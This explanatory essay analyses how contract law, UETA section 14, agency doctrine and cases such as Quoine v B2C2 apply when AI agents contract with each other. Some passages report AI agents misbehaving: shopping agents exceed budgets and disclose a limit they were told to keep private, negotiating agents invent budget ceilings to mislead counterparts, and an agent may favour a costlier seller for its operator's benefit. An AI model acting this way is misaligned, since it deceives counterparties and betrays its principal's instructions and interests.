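# What breaks when AI agents contract with AI agents

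## What contract law and economics assume about the parties

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Contract law determines when people have made one, what it requires of them, and what one side can recover if the other breaks it. Economists study why people sign contracts, what those contracts leave out, and why people so often keep them without a lawsuit. Both fields developed around human beings, who mean something by their words, can answer questions about that meaning afterwards, and may want to do business with each other again.

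Firms have begun to hand this work to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as negotiating or paying. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. A legal agent, by contrast, is a person whom the law treats as able to bind a principal. An AI agent does not qualify because the law of agency requires an agent to be a legal person, as the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes. According to the American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, commerce still depends on people being able to verify who is taking part, understand what they intend and hold them to account, and AI agents do not fit neatly with any of these requirements.

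Suppose a company that builds pumps runs low on a machined part. At two in the morning, its AI agent contacts a supplier's AI agent, and after a few messages they agree on 1,000 parts at $40 each, with delivery in ten days and payment thirty days after delivery. The supplier's agent attaches its standard terms, and the buyer's agent accepts them. Nobody at either company reads the messages or the terms. The supplier ships the parts on the tenth day, and they arrive on the fourteenth. The buyer, whose assembly line has stood idle in the meantime, refuses to pay in full.

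### From offer to dispute

A judge would first ask whether the companies have a contract at all. Under the objective theory, agreement depends on what the parties' words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, not on their private thoughts. The classic example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia. On the Saturday before Christmas 1952, W. O. Lucy walked into A. H. Zehmer's restaurant and bet that Zehmer would not take $50,000 for his farm. The men drank and argued for half an hour or more. Zehmer then wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check, and he and his wife signed it. He later testified that he had been "high as a Georgia pine" and had only wanted Lucy to admit that he did not have the money.

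The trial court dismissed Lucy's suit, but the appeal judges reversed and ordered the sale. Zehmer had rewritten the note to change "I" to "We", the men had included a term about title, and Lucy had gone to a lawyer the following Monday. Zehmer had told his wife that it was a joke, but he whispered so that Lucy would not hear. "The mental assent of the parties is not requisite," the judges held, except when one party has a hidden meaning that the other knows about.

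A rule that ignores private thoughts seems to suit software that may have none. Linarelli (2019), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract*, compares the rule to the Turing test, which judges a machine by its answers alone, and quotes Judge Learned Hand's remark that the usual meaning of a party's words would bind him even if "twenty bishops" proved that he had meant something else. But the legal scholar James Toomey, whose work Arbel and Hoffman (2026) cite in *Generative Gap Filling*, argues that an AI model can no more intend to conclude a contract than a cloud that happens to form words can intend a message. They disagree about whether outward signs are enough in themselves or are only evidence of a mind that everyone assumes is there. The Virginia judges did not have to decide this because Zehmer plainly had a mind.

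For the pump parts the choice may not matter much, because the companies are the parties. The law binds them mainly through an attribution rule, which treats what a program did as the act of the person who deployed it. Gilbert + Tobin also describe a route that needs no such rule. A scholar named Oliver argues that switching on a contracting program is itself conduct that communicates an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. Lauren Scholz, another scholar the firm quotes, doubts that this works when the principal's instructions are vague, because they then show too little intention to support a promise.

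So formation is the part of contract law that cares least about minds. The later doctrines care more.

Suppose the supplier's agent had quoted $4 a part instead of $40. An error by one party, called a unilateral mistake, can undo a contract, typically if the other party knew of it. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001), a newspaper had printed a used Jaguar's price as $25,995 when the dealer wanted $37,995. The California Supreme Court held that the advertisement was an offer, because a reader would have taken it for one, and that the buyer had accepted it. But the court let the dealer out of the contract because of the mistake. The older rule required that the buyer had known of the error or caused it, and this buyer had done neither. The court followed a newer rule, which also gives relief where enforcement would be unconscionable.

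They also repeated an earlier distinction between a clerical slip and an error of judgment. Someone who misjudges a deal still meant to make it, but someone held to a slip gets a deal he never intended. A $4 quote from an AI agent fits neither category well, because no typist hit the wrong key and no manager misjudged the market. The question of whether the buyer "knew" is also hard to apply at two in the morning, when everyone who worked for the buyer was asleep.

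Suppose instead that the price was right, but the standard terms let the supplier double it after acceptance. A court can refuse to enforce a contract as unconscionable if it came about through an unfair process and has grossly unfair terms. For sales of goods in the United States, this rule is in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has enacted. Under the New York State Senate's text of *Unconscionable Contract or Clause*, a judge may reject the whole contract, drop the offending clause or limit its effect. The official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with its own version, gives the aim as preventing "oppression and unfair surprise" and rules out using the doctrine to undo a bargain merely because one side was stronger. Surprise is an odd thing to look for when no person read the contract. A tired purchasing manager might miss a clause on page nine,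 whereas software processes every page, and the people at the pump company find out about the clause only when the invoice arrives.

Each side of a binding contract owes the other good faith, the duty to perform honestly and without defeating the contract's purpose. The Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 1-304* provides that every contract under the Code "imposes an obligation of good faith in its performance and enforcement". The drafters' comment in CALI's *Official Comments to Article 3* defines good faith as honesty in fact together with reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing, and distinguishes unfair dealing from carelessness. The supplier shipped on the last possible day. If a scheduling error caused that, the supplier was careless at worst. If its agent held the parts back to press for earlier payment, the supplier has a good-faith problem. If a human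 dispatcher had handled the shipment, the buyer's lawyer would ask the dispatcher why it went out so late.

The companies disagree about whether "delivery in ten days" means that the parts must leave the supplier by then or reach the buyer by then. When a contract's words are unclear, the Vermont Legislature's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade* lets a judge consider how the parties have carried out this contract so far, how they handled earlier ones, and what people in the trade normally do. Clear words take priority over all of these, and the parties' own conduct takes priority over trade custom.

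Some of this applies easily to AI agents. The pump company still belongs to a trade, and a trade usage it should know about counts even if no person was paying attention at the time. Conduct under the contract is less reliable evidence, because the statute requires that the other party accepted the performance "with knowledge" of its nature and had a chance to object. If the order had called for weekly shipments, and the buyer's agent had logged each late one and told nobody, it is hard to say whether the buyer had accepted lateness. Arbel and Hoffman argue more broadly that every tool courts use to interpret contracts presupposes a human principal whose state of mind the court is trying to discover. Agency law can make an act the principal's own, but it doesn't determine the meaning of a clause the principal never read.

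### Why every contract has gaps

The quarrel over ten days arose because a phrase had two readings, but often the contract has no phrase that covers the situation. A contract is incomplete if it does not provide for every situation that may arise, and in practice all contracts are incomplete. Hart (2017) writes in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that real contracts are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". He imagines a power plant that is built next to a coal mine and signs a contract for many years of coal. The parties cannot list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters, and the mine may be within its rights to supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to produce. The plant has no other mine nearby, so the mine's owner can demand a high price to switch to coal with less ash. Economists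 call this the hold-up problem, in which a party that has spent money on a deal may then have to accept a worse price.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why contracts have gaps. The parties cannot foresee everything, and some events they do foresee are not worth the cost of drafting a clause. Other terms are useless because no court could establish the facts at a reasonable cost. For example, "the supplier shall make the parts with care" is easy to write, but proving a breach might take a month of expert evidence. The paper notes that even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since the parties presumably did not mean it to hold if a hurricane wiped out the crop or the peas were rotten.

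People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. They may expect to renegotiate when they know more, or prefer to leave a point to a judge who will have better information. Sometimes a party doesn't raise a point because doing so would reveal a concern. For example, a supplier that asks for a clause on strikes shows the buyer that it fears a strike.

*AI and the law* (2024) illustrates the cost of drafting with a simple model in which a man named Quincy is buying a used van and can pay a lawyer to cover more or fewer contingencies. Each one he covers reduces the expected cost of a later dispute, but each is harder to draft than the last. He stops where the marginal cost of covering another equals its marginal benefit, probably before the contract is complete. If AI agents can draft further clauses for almost nothing, it should be worth including many more. Cheaper drafting does not help with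 facts that no court can verify, and it helps with foresight only to the extent that the software can identify contingencies people missed.

The law fills some of the gaps that contracts leave. Default rules are terms the law supplies unless the parties choose others. Where no default fits, a court may supply the missing term itself, which lawyers call gap filling. In the English case of *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863), one of Arbel and Hoffman's examples, a music hall burned down, and the judges held that both sides' duties had depended on its continued existence, though the contract did not say so.

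Scholars have long worried that a judge who supplies a missing term is writing her own preferences into the deal. The worry assumes that the rest of the contract offers little evidence of what the parties wanted. Arbel and Hoffman tested that assumption by hiding negotiated terms in real contracts and asking readers to predict them. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, while experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and large language models 88%. This is strong evidence that a judge can rely on more than her own views, at least for terms that parties usually write down. Extending the result to terms they never thought of is an inference. Readers can predict the hidden terms from the visible ones because somebody traded one against another, and Arbel and Hoffman warn that AI agents assemble a text through a different process.

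Most gaps in contracts never reach a judge. The parties settle some of them by custom, and many more because they want to trade again. Relational enforcement means keeping promises for the sake of future business or reputation, without a court. A supplier that hopes for next year's order will replace a cracked part without checking whether the contract requires it.

### The instructions and the contract

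The overnight purchase involves two relationships. The pump company gave instructions to its own AI agent, and it has a contract with the supplier. A failure in one relationship is easy to mistake for a failure in the other.

Instructions have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the goal that a designer gives an AI system as an incomplete contract, and call errors in it "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Human legal agents also receive incomplete instructions, and the law deals with the gaps through implied authority. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a principal who sends someone to post a document overnight for up to $100 and does not name a courier. The legal agent has implied authority to make any reasonable choice, but if he spends $150 without authority, he owes the principal the extra $50.

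An AI agent can't be held personally liable for overspending, a threat that keeps human agents within bounds. Such overspending does happen. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. In an experiment that Gilbert + Tobin describe, AI agents shopping for mobile phones paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, and the rate rose toward 20% when the budget was in the middle range. The agents also routinely revealed the user's budget limit after being told to keep it private. Riedl and Desai add a problem of loyalty. An AI agent might pass over an item at $425 and buy the same item at $450 because the company that runs the agent has an arrangement with the seller, and the user would never learn of the cheaper offer.

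Suppose the pumps carry drinking water, and the parts arrive without the necessary safety certificate. If the purchasing manager forgot to tell the buyer's agent about certificates, the instructions were at fault. The contract may be clear, and the buyer probably has to pay, because the supplier delivered the ordinary parts it called for. If the manager did mention certificates, but the two agents discussed "suitable" parts without settling what that meant, the problem is in the contract, and a court has a term to interpret. In both cases the buyer has parts it can't use and sincerely objects that it never agreed to buy them. Only the buyer's records, which the supplier has never seen, show which case it is.

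### Fixed rules and language models

Machines have made contracts for a long time. Gilbert + Tobin describe a range from parking machines, which offer terms that a person fixed in advance, through airline pricing to share trading with algorithms on both sides. An airline may not know the fare when it sells a ticket, though the passenger does, and in algorithmic share trading neither the seller nor the buyer knows the price. Lawyers can still say that whoever deployed the program intended the price, having chosen the rule it followed. Holder and McDonald (2026) make the same point about electronic data interchange in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*. Companies' computers have used these systems to exchange standard orders for decades. Each order follows from rules that a person set, and the same data always produces the same order.

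Most current AI agents run on a language model, which builds a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce different replies. An operator can turn off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token.

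Even so, replies may differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computers running these models process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic and slightly alter the results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows may differ. For example, a supplier's agent might write "in ten days" when traffic is light and "within ten business days" when it is heavy.

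This variation is largely an engineering choice. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes work in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got identical output from a small model, Qwen3-8B, in 1,000 repeated runs, but throughput (the amount of text the system produces in a given time) fell by about 61.5%. A later project, LLM-42, enforces repeatable output only for the requests that need it, which would suit a negotiation. Companies that rent their models face a further difficulty. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may replace a model without changing its name.

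Reproducing a $4 quote would also prove less about the supplier's AI agent than about an old ordering program that follows a fixed rule. By rerunning the old program, a lawyer can trace the quote to a line of code and ask the programmer about it. The AI agent will quote $4 again if it is rerun under perfect conditions, but nobody at the supplier ever chose a rule that makes the price $4.

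## The US statute that lets two programs form a contract

In nearly every American state, the supplier's $4 quote could become a term of a contract even though nobody chose the price or read the messages. The rule that allows this is older than language models. It comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), known as UETA, a model law that 49 states have adopted. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for the states, set up a committee in 1996 to write a law on "the use of electronic communications and records in contractual transactions", according to Gabriel (2000), a member of that committee.

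UETA's drafters were mostly concerned with the many legal requirements for written and signed documents. A Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study had found more than 2,500 state laws that required people to keep cancelled checks. UETA gives electronic records and signatures the same standing as paper ones. The drafters stressed that it was "NOT a general contracting statute" and that it would leave the ordinary rules of contract unchanged.

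### What section 14 does

Section 14 covers automated transactions, in which at least one side has no individual reviewing the messages in the ordinary course of business. Under its first paragraph, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent is a program, or other automated means, that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. AI agents fit that definition easily. The second paragraph covers contracts between a program and a person, such as a customer on a bookseller's website. The third leaves the terms of the contract to the other law that applies to it. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is an enacted version that follows the model almost word for word.

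The pump company and its supplier would therefore have trouble arguing that they had no contract on the grounds that everyone was asleep. Under another section of UETA, a message counts as received once it reaches the system that the recipient uses for such messages, even if no one knows it is there.

In their official comment, the drafters say that if no person is present, the intention to contract "flows from the programing and use of the machine". They had electronic data interchange in mind. In their example, a carmaker's computer sends an order when preset conditions arise, and the supplier's computer confirms it because the order falls within limits the supplier has set. People at both companies decided on those conditions, so their intention is easy to find in the programming. The comment describes an electronic agent as a tool with "no independent volition of its own", and its user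 as generally responsible for the results.

Citing a 1996 article by Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, the drafters wrote that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to take account of the new abilities. They did not say what difference that should make to the user.

With a language model, only the part of the comment's explanation about using the machine still works well. Nothing the supplier programmed produced the $4 price, but it did use the machine by switching it on and letting it trade. That is probably enough, because section 14 doesn't require anyone to foresee the terms. But the intention is weaker, because the supplier intended to make contracts in general and not this one in particular.

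Congress passed a similar rule in June 2000. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because electronic agents were involved, as long as their actions are "legally attributable" to the person who would be bound. E-SIGN does not supply a rule for deciding when they are. UETA is less clear on this point. Its drafters write in the preface that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine", but they also leave it to other law to determine whether a record is attributable to a particular person. They leave most of the law of mistake outside the Act as well.

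### Toomey's objection

In *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, Toomey argues that outward signs of agreement are never enough in themselves. David Hoffman, who co-wrote the gap-filling study with Arbel, describes and answers the argument in a blog post, *Agentic...Zombies?* By his account, Toomey begins with two language models that have no connection to anyone's affairs. One offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and the other accepts. A reasonable person who read the exchange would think it was a deal. Under the objective theory, taken at face value, a court should enforce that deal. Toomey thinks this is absurd, and that a theory that leads to this result must be wrong.

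Toomey gives two reasons for thinking it absurd, the first of which is about language. Some philosophers hold that what a speaker means is whatever the speaker is trying to communicate, and in Toomey's view a language model isn't trying to communicate anything. Others hold that a well-formed sentence has a literal meaning regardless of who produced it, but he argues that even they accept that words need some intentional source to count as communication. This is why he makes the comparison with clouds that happen to form a sentence.

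Toomey's other reason is that the justifications for enforcing promises all refer to the mental states of persons. People defend enforcement because it respects the parties' choices, protects those who rely on a promise, supports relationships or makes use of what traders know about the market. The two models made no choice that a court could respect, and neither will be worse off if the widgets never arrive. So even if their words had a literal meaning, a court would have no reason to enforce them.

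Instead of the strong objective theory, Toomey adopts the view of the late legal scholar Larry Solan, who treated the objective theory as a rule of evidence. Courts want to enforce what people really agreed to, but they distrust what a party says afterwards about his own private thoughts. On this view, Zehmer lost his farm because the judges had no good reason to believe his claim that he was joking. Hoffman mostly agrees, and notes that Lucy also had to believe the deal was real. That requirement would be unnecessary under a theory based only on outward signs.

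Toomey accepts that some automated trades can be binding. Two people can agree in advance to accept whatever a program produces, and a court that enforces the result is enforcing their agreement. Business partners signed such agreements in the days of electronic data interchange, and UETA's drafters cite a model one from 1990. If the pump company and its supplier had signed one, Toomey would accept their contract. If their AI agents had found each other online without one, he would have to look for the human agreement elsewhere, perhaps in the two companies' decisions to deploy the agents, which would bring him close to the drafters' own answer.

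### Replies to Toomey

Hoffman first replies that legislatures have already dealt with the problem. He reads section 14 as an attribution rule. Toomey calls this a fiction that needs its own justification. It may be one, but judges in 49 states still have to apply the statute. Hoffman's reply works well against the claim that no contract can exist, but it is weaker on who made the contract because the drafters left so much to other law.

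Hoffman's second reply is that the AI agents in real disputes will belong to companies that deployed them to deal with people or with other companies' agents. Courts will not see two models chatting on no one's behalf. The principals, he writes, will have "authorized the agent but not the transaction". He doubts that all such cases can be treated as a prior agreement to accept a program's output. A company may not have known what its AI agent was agreeing to, and may have deliberately avoided finding out.

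Hoffman's third reply is that there are good reasons to enforce these contracts. A supplier may have shipped goods in reliance on one. Holding a trial over every automated purchase to find out whether a human had really agreed to it would be expensive. And if "my agent did it, not me" were a defense, companies would deploy AI agents more aggressively and disclaim responsibility for more of what the agents did. He points out that AI providers' terms of use already disclaim all warranties and any promise of accuracy.

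This last reply is the most damaging, because it accepts Toomey's premise that reasons for enforcement must refer to minds. The people who packed and shipped the pump parts expected payment, and their reliance justifies holding the buyer to a purchase. It is a weaker reason to hold the buyer to every clause in the supplier's standard terms, since those people hadn't read the terms either.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, see less of a problem. They argue that courts use intent to decide which arrangements have legal effect and who should bear a loss, and that legal intent has never been a description of someone's inner life. Courts have long attributed intent to corporations, which have no minds. On Gervais and Nay's account, a contract needs assent attributable to someone who can bear responsibility for it, but whatever physically produced the assent doesn't need a mind.

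They apply the same reasoning to broad instructions such as "negotiate the best available terms". A principal that gives an AI agent so much discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it, and usually knows more about the system than the other side does. To show how far the results can stray from the instructions, Gervais and Nay ran 100 negotiations between AI agents that had no contract templates or negotiating playbook. The final agreements contained terms that were not in the prompts. The agents also misled each other by inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints. Principals are generally liable for a legal agent's misrepresentations within the scope of its authority, so a company could be liable for its AI agent's false statements even if no one at the company had thought of them.

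All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds. Gervais and Nay take this as a sign of structured behavior that can support attribution. But an agent that always reaches a deal may also fail to reject bad deals, and its principal might not consider that reliable.

### Tool or legal agent

UETA leaves questions of attribution to other law, and Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter (chief drafter) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, thinks agency law is the wrong category, though it is an obvious place to look. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews DeMott's forthcoming article, which describes an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". It is not the legal agent of either, because agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, in which the legal agent owes duties to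 the principal and needs its own assets to pay for any losses it causes. Software can't consent and has no assets. DeMott warns that if lawyers borrow from agency law selectively, they will use its terms without the rules that give them meaning.

DeMott does see a use for apparent authority. If a firm leads others reasonably to believe that someone may act for it, the firm is bound by what that person does within the apparent limits, whatever its private instructions were. DeMott thinks this could also apply when a firm presents an AI agent as acting for it. Gervais and Nay agree. Mik is doubtful, because someone who uses a tool is responsible for it anyway. She adds that the doctrine depends on a third party who sees both a representative and the firm it represents, whereas someone who deals with a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably sees only Amazon. She expects the doctrine to be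 even harder to apply between two AI agents. In the overnight pump deal, for example, nobody at the supplier was awake to form a belief about the buyer's agent.

Stern and Greenwood point out in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that the company operating an AI shopping assistant is a legal person, and a court might still treat it as its customers' legal agent. The company would then owe them a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in their interests. A customer whose assistant made a bad purchase could sue the company, but would not necessarily be released from the purchase.

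Desai and Riedl (2026) focus less on the classification in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. Because the threat of personal liability doesn't restrain software, they use agency law to identify harms and look to software design to avoid them. Much of their argument relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), which specify how one program must format a request to another and what it will get back.

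Desai and Riedl imagine a historian called Marla who asks an AI agent to buy anything on an obscure theory of evolution and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book for $24 million, because two sellers' pricing programs have driven each other's prices up. (Something very similar happened to a book about flies on Amazon in 2011.) The agent orders the book through the seller's API, and the seller's system sends a request to Marla's credit card company, which declines the charge because it exceeds her limit, so the purchase fails. Desai and Riedl argue that such limits may restrain an AI agent more reliably than the law restrains a human agent.

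This argument is persuasive for retail purchases where the risk is paying too much. A card company checks the amount and the cardholder's credentials, but it doesn't check whether the buyer has agreed to pay the seller's legal bills. Businesses that trade on credit have less of this protection. The pump company doesn't have to pay until thirty days after delivery, so no bank has to approve the order when the two AI agents make it. The company could set a spending limit in its own software, but to guard against other terms, it would have to anticipate them too.

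Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, concludes that existing doctrine is flexible enough to handle these systems' legal status, the validity of their contracts and their unexpected outputs. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, thinks that agency law's current tools are inadequate but would rework them rather than abandon them. Zhai is surely right that two programs can form a contract, at least in the United States. Flexibility is less helpful on the other questions, because a company that wants to know its risks before it deploys an AI agent can't wait for a judge to decide which way a flexible doctrine applies.

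### What tribunals have decided

The case that comes up most often in this debate is a Canadian one, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the airline's terms did not allow retroactive refunds. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and held Air Canada liable for the refund.

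The tribunal could attribute the promise to the airline without calling the chatbot a legal agent, which fits the view that the chatbot was a tool. But the customer won for negligent misrepresentation, so the case doesn't establish that a chatbot can make a contract. The customer was also a person, who read the promise and relied on it.

No 2026 court decision on a contract made by a language-model agent has turned up, though one may exist. According to FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*, a US federal court issued a preliminary injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity* in March 2026, finding that an AI shopping agent may have broken federal hacking law by entering a site whose owner had forbidden it, even with the user's permission. The case concerned access to a website, not whether an AI agent's purchases are valid contracts. Later that year, the law firm Ballard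 Spahr (2026) told retailers that state and federal courts were still working out how to regulate such tools.

### Twelve thousand purchases in a weekend

Hoffman expects harder cases soon. He and Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs the American Arbitration Association, have written a white paper on the disputes that AI agents are likely to cause. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* introduces the paper and its warning that courts will have to use doctrines designed for other circumstances.

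In one of its scenarios, as Hoffman summarizes it, a company gives a procurement agent broad authority, and the agent makes 12,000 purchases from hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause requiring the company to indemnify the supplier, meaning to cover certain of the supplier's losses. On Monday the company's staff, unaware of the clause, accept the goods, move the shipments and pay the invoices.

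Section 14 rules out the argument that no contracts exist because no human read them. The company has a better argument that its AI procurement agent had no authority to accept that clause. A legal agent's actual authority depends partly on its own state of mind. Desai and Riedl quote the *Restatement*, under which authority is missing if the agent "did not believe, or could not reasonably have believed" that the principal had agreed to the act. A judge can't sensibly ask what the AI agent believed. She could ask what a reasonable buyer with the same instructions would have believed, but the instructions contained an error, so she would have to decide whether to go by the instructions as they were or as the company meant them to be.

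The suppliers might rely on apparent authority instead, which depends on whether they reasonably believed the procurement agent had authority to act for the company. A supplier would have a good argument if its sales manager had dealt with the agent for months and the company had always paid the supplier's invoices. A supplier that used its own AI agent would first have to identify a person who held that belief.

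If the company wins on authority, it still has to explain what happened on Monday. Under ratification, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act is bound as if she had authorized it, including, in Hoffman's account, to terms she never saw. The company would answer that it didn't know the act was unauthorized. The suppliers would accuse it of willful blindness, meaning it deliberately avoided finding out.

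The number of contracts helps the suppliers, at least at first. At five minutes each, the weekend's contracts would take a person 1,000 hours to read, and a company that sets up purchasing on this scale knows that nobody will read most of them. Still, a company that checked a sample every morning and happened to miss the clause is in a different position from one that checked nothing. The position also changes once someone notices the clause. If a manager finds it in a contract on Tuesday, every delivery the company accepts after that starts to look like knowing acceptance, but refusing deliveries may force the company to stop production.

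In an interview with Consumer Finance Monitor, McCormack and Hoffman discussed class actions over mistakes that AI agents repeat across thousands or even millions of transactions. A bad clause in one contract might not be worth a lawsuit, but the same clause in 12,000 contracts probably is.

The dispute over whether an AI agent is a legal agent matters in practice because agency law treats a principal as knowing the material facts its legal agent knows. DeMott suggests that applying this rule to AI agents could simplify litigation. It would be very hard on the procurement company. Because its AI agent had processed the clause on Saturday, the company would count as having known about it before the first truck arrived. Mik urges caution, because courts developed the rule for knowledge in human heads, and it is difficult to extract what a neural network "knows".

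If the AI agent is only a tool, the company doesn't acquire its knowledge in this way. But it may not need to ratify anything, because it made the contracts itself with a tool it had set up badly, much as if it had sent out 12,000 order forms with the wrong box ticked. It would then have to argue that it made a mistake, and showing that the suppliers knew about the error would usually help. Where a supplier's side was also automated, the company would have to show that someone there knew about the mistake even though nobody had read the contract.

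## Quoine v B2C2: a mistake between two trading programs

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether an obvious error undid thirteen cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made overnight. Nobody on either side knew about the trades until hours later. The five judges knew of no earlier case on unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading, and they split four to one.

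### The night of April 19, 2017

Quoine ran an exchange where people swapped one cryptocurrency for another. Its order book listed everyone's current offers to buy and sell. Quoine was also the exchange's main market-maker, a trader that constantly posts offers both to buy and to sell so that others have someone to trade with. Its chief technical officer estimated that Quoine did about 98% of the market-making on the exchange. A program called the Quoter collected prices from other exchanges and used them to set Quoine's offers.

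On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the login passwords for several critical systems and forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter. The program lost its price feed and stopped posting offers to trade ether (ETH) for bitcoin (BTC). The setting that controlled error messages was off, so none appeared. Over the next six days, other traders used up the old offers.

B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software calculated its prices from the 20 best offers in the order book. Boonen foresaw that the book might be empty, so he gave the software a fallback price, called a "deep price". For sales of ether, he first set it at a very high number, then at 50 bitcoin, and finally at 10 bitcoin, compared with a market price of about 0.04 bitcoin.

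Two other customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and a trader named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. To protect such loans, the exchange's software kept estimating what it would cost each borrower to buy the ether back at the prices in the order book. If a borrower's collateral looked too small, the software bought the ether on the borrower's behalf at the best price available. Around midnight on April 19, with hardly any ordinary offers left, it calculated that both borrowers had too little collateral and placed their orders at the best prices available, which were B2C2's.

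The trades went through at or slightly below 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, so its account balance fell far below zero. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine canceled the trades that day and reversed the transfers.

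B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Under Quoine's terms, filled orders were "irreversible". The company had also posted a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that it hadn't given users enough notice to make the statement part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining defense was that the trades were invalid because the borrowers had made a mistake.

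### A wrong price or a wrong assumption

Singapore law has two versions of unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void, as if it had never existed, when one party was wrong about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. Equity, a more flexible body of rules, lets a judge set a contract aside when the other party only ought to have known of the mistake, provided that party also behaved unconscionably.

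The common-law version doesn't cover every error. In *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case, a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer and then refused them because he had wanted old ones. The trainer would be bound even if the farmer knew he thought the oats were old, unless the farmer also knew he thought the farmer was promising old oats. *Statoil*, a 2008 English case, is harsher. A company settled a shipping claim after its employee mistook the date a ship had finished unloading. An employee on the other side noticed the error and said nothing, but the settlement was still binding because the date was not one of its terms.

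Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, classified the borrowers' error the same way. The trial judge had found that the borrowers believed they were buying close to the market price, and had treated this as a mistake about the price term. The majority disagreed, because both programs had arrived at the price as their designers intended. The borrowers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, or that some safeguard would stop the trading if it did.

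Even the dissenting judge accepted this point as a matter of common law. But if a price can't be a mistake as long as the program that set it ran as designed, people who let software set their prices will seldom be able to plead a mistake about price.

### Whose knowledge counts

The majority had not decided whether equity might also cover wrong assumptions, so they also considered what B2C2 knew. Quoine wanted them to imagine that the traders had met on the floor of an exchange just before the deal. The majority called this "wholly artificial" because the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not contracted for a chance to review the results.

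The Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the programmer instead. B2C2's software was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, and it could only do what Boonen had set it to do. A judge could therefore trace the price back to Boonen and ask why he had chosen it. His knowledge was relevant from the time of programming until the contract was formed. If he had learned on April 18 that the exchange was failing and left his software running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted.

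The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected that no programmer can know about a future mistake. The majority answered that the programmer doesn't need to foresee the details. Under their test, a judge asks whether the programmer, when writing the program, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

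Boonen wanted to keep his software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He knew that the order book might empty, but he thought a trade at the fallback price was unlikely and had never considered what would happen to people trading with borrowed ether. The trial judge had called his design opportunistic but not sinister. His email came too late to show what he knew before the trades, and the majority thought that someone who had planned to exploit a breakdown would hardly have reacted that way. B2C2 won its contract claim.

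### Lord Mance's dissent

The majority had asked only what Boonen believed in advance about his fallback price. Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court who sat on the panel, thought that this left out the state of the market when the contract was made, which in an ordinary case is often how one party knows the other has made a mistake. If a buyer offers a price per pound in a trade that prices goods by the piece, a seller who knows the market realizes that the buyer has used the wrong word. Lord Mance argued that to meet the majority's test, Boonen would have needed either prophetic foresight or a belief that every possible trade at that price would be an error.

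He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords," and proposed that a judge should ask whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have seen the trades as the result of a gross, unintended error. A judge could answer this even if no one was watching when the trades were made. Relief would come from equity, so a judge could refuse it if an innocent third party had acquired rights in the meantime.

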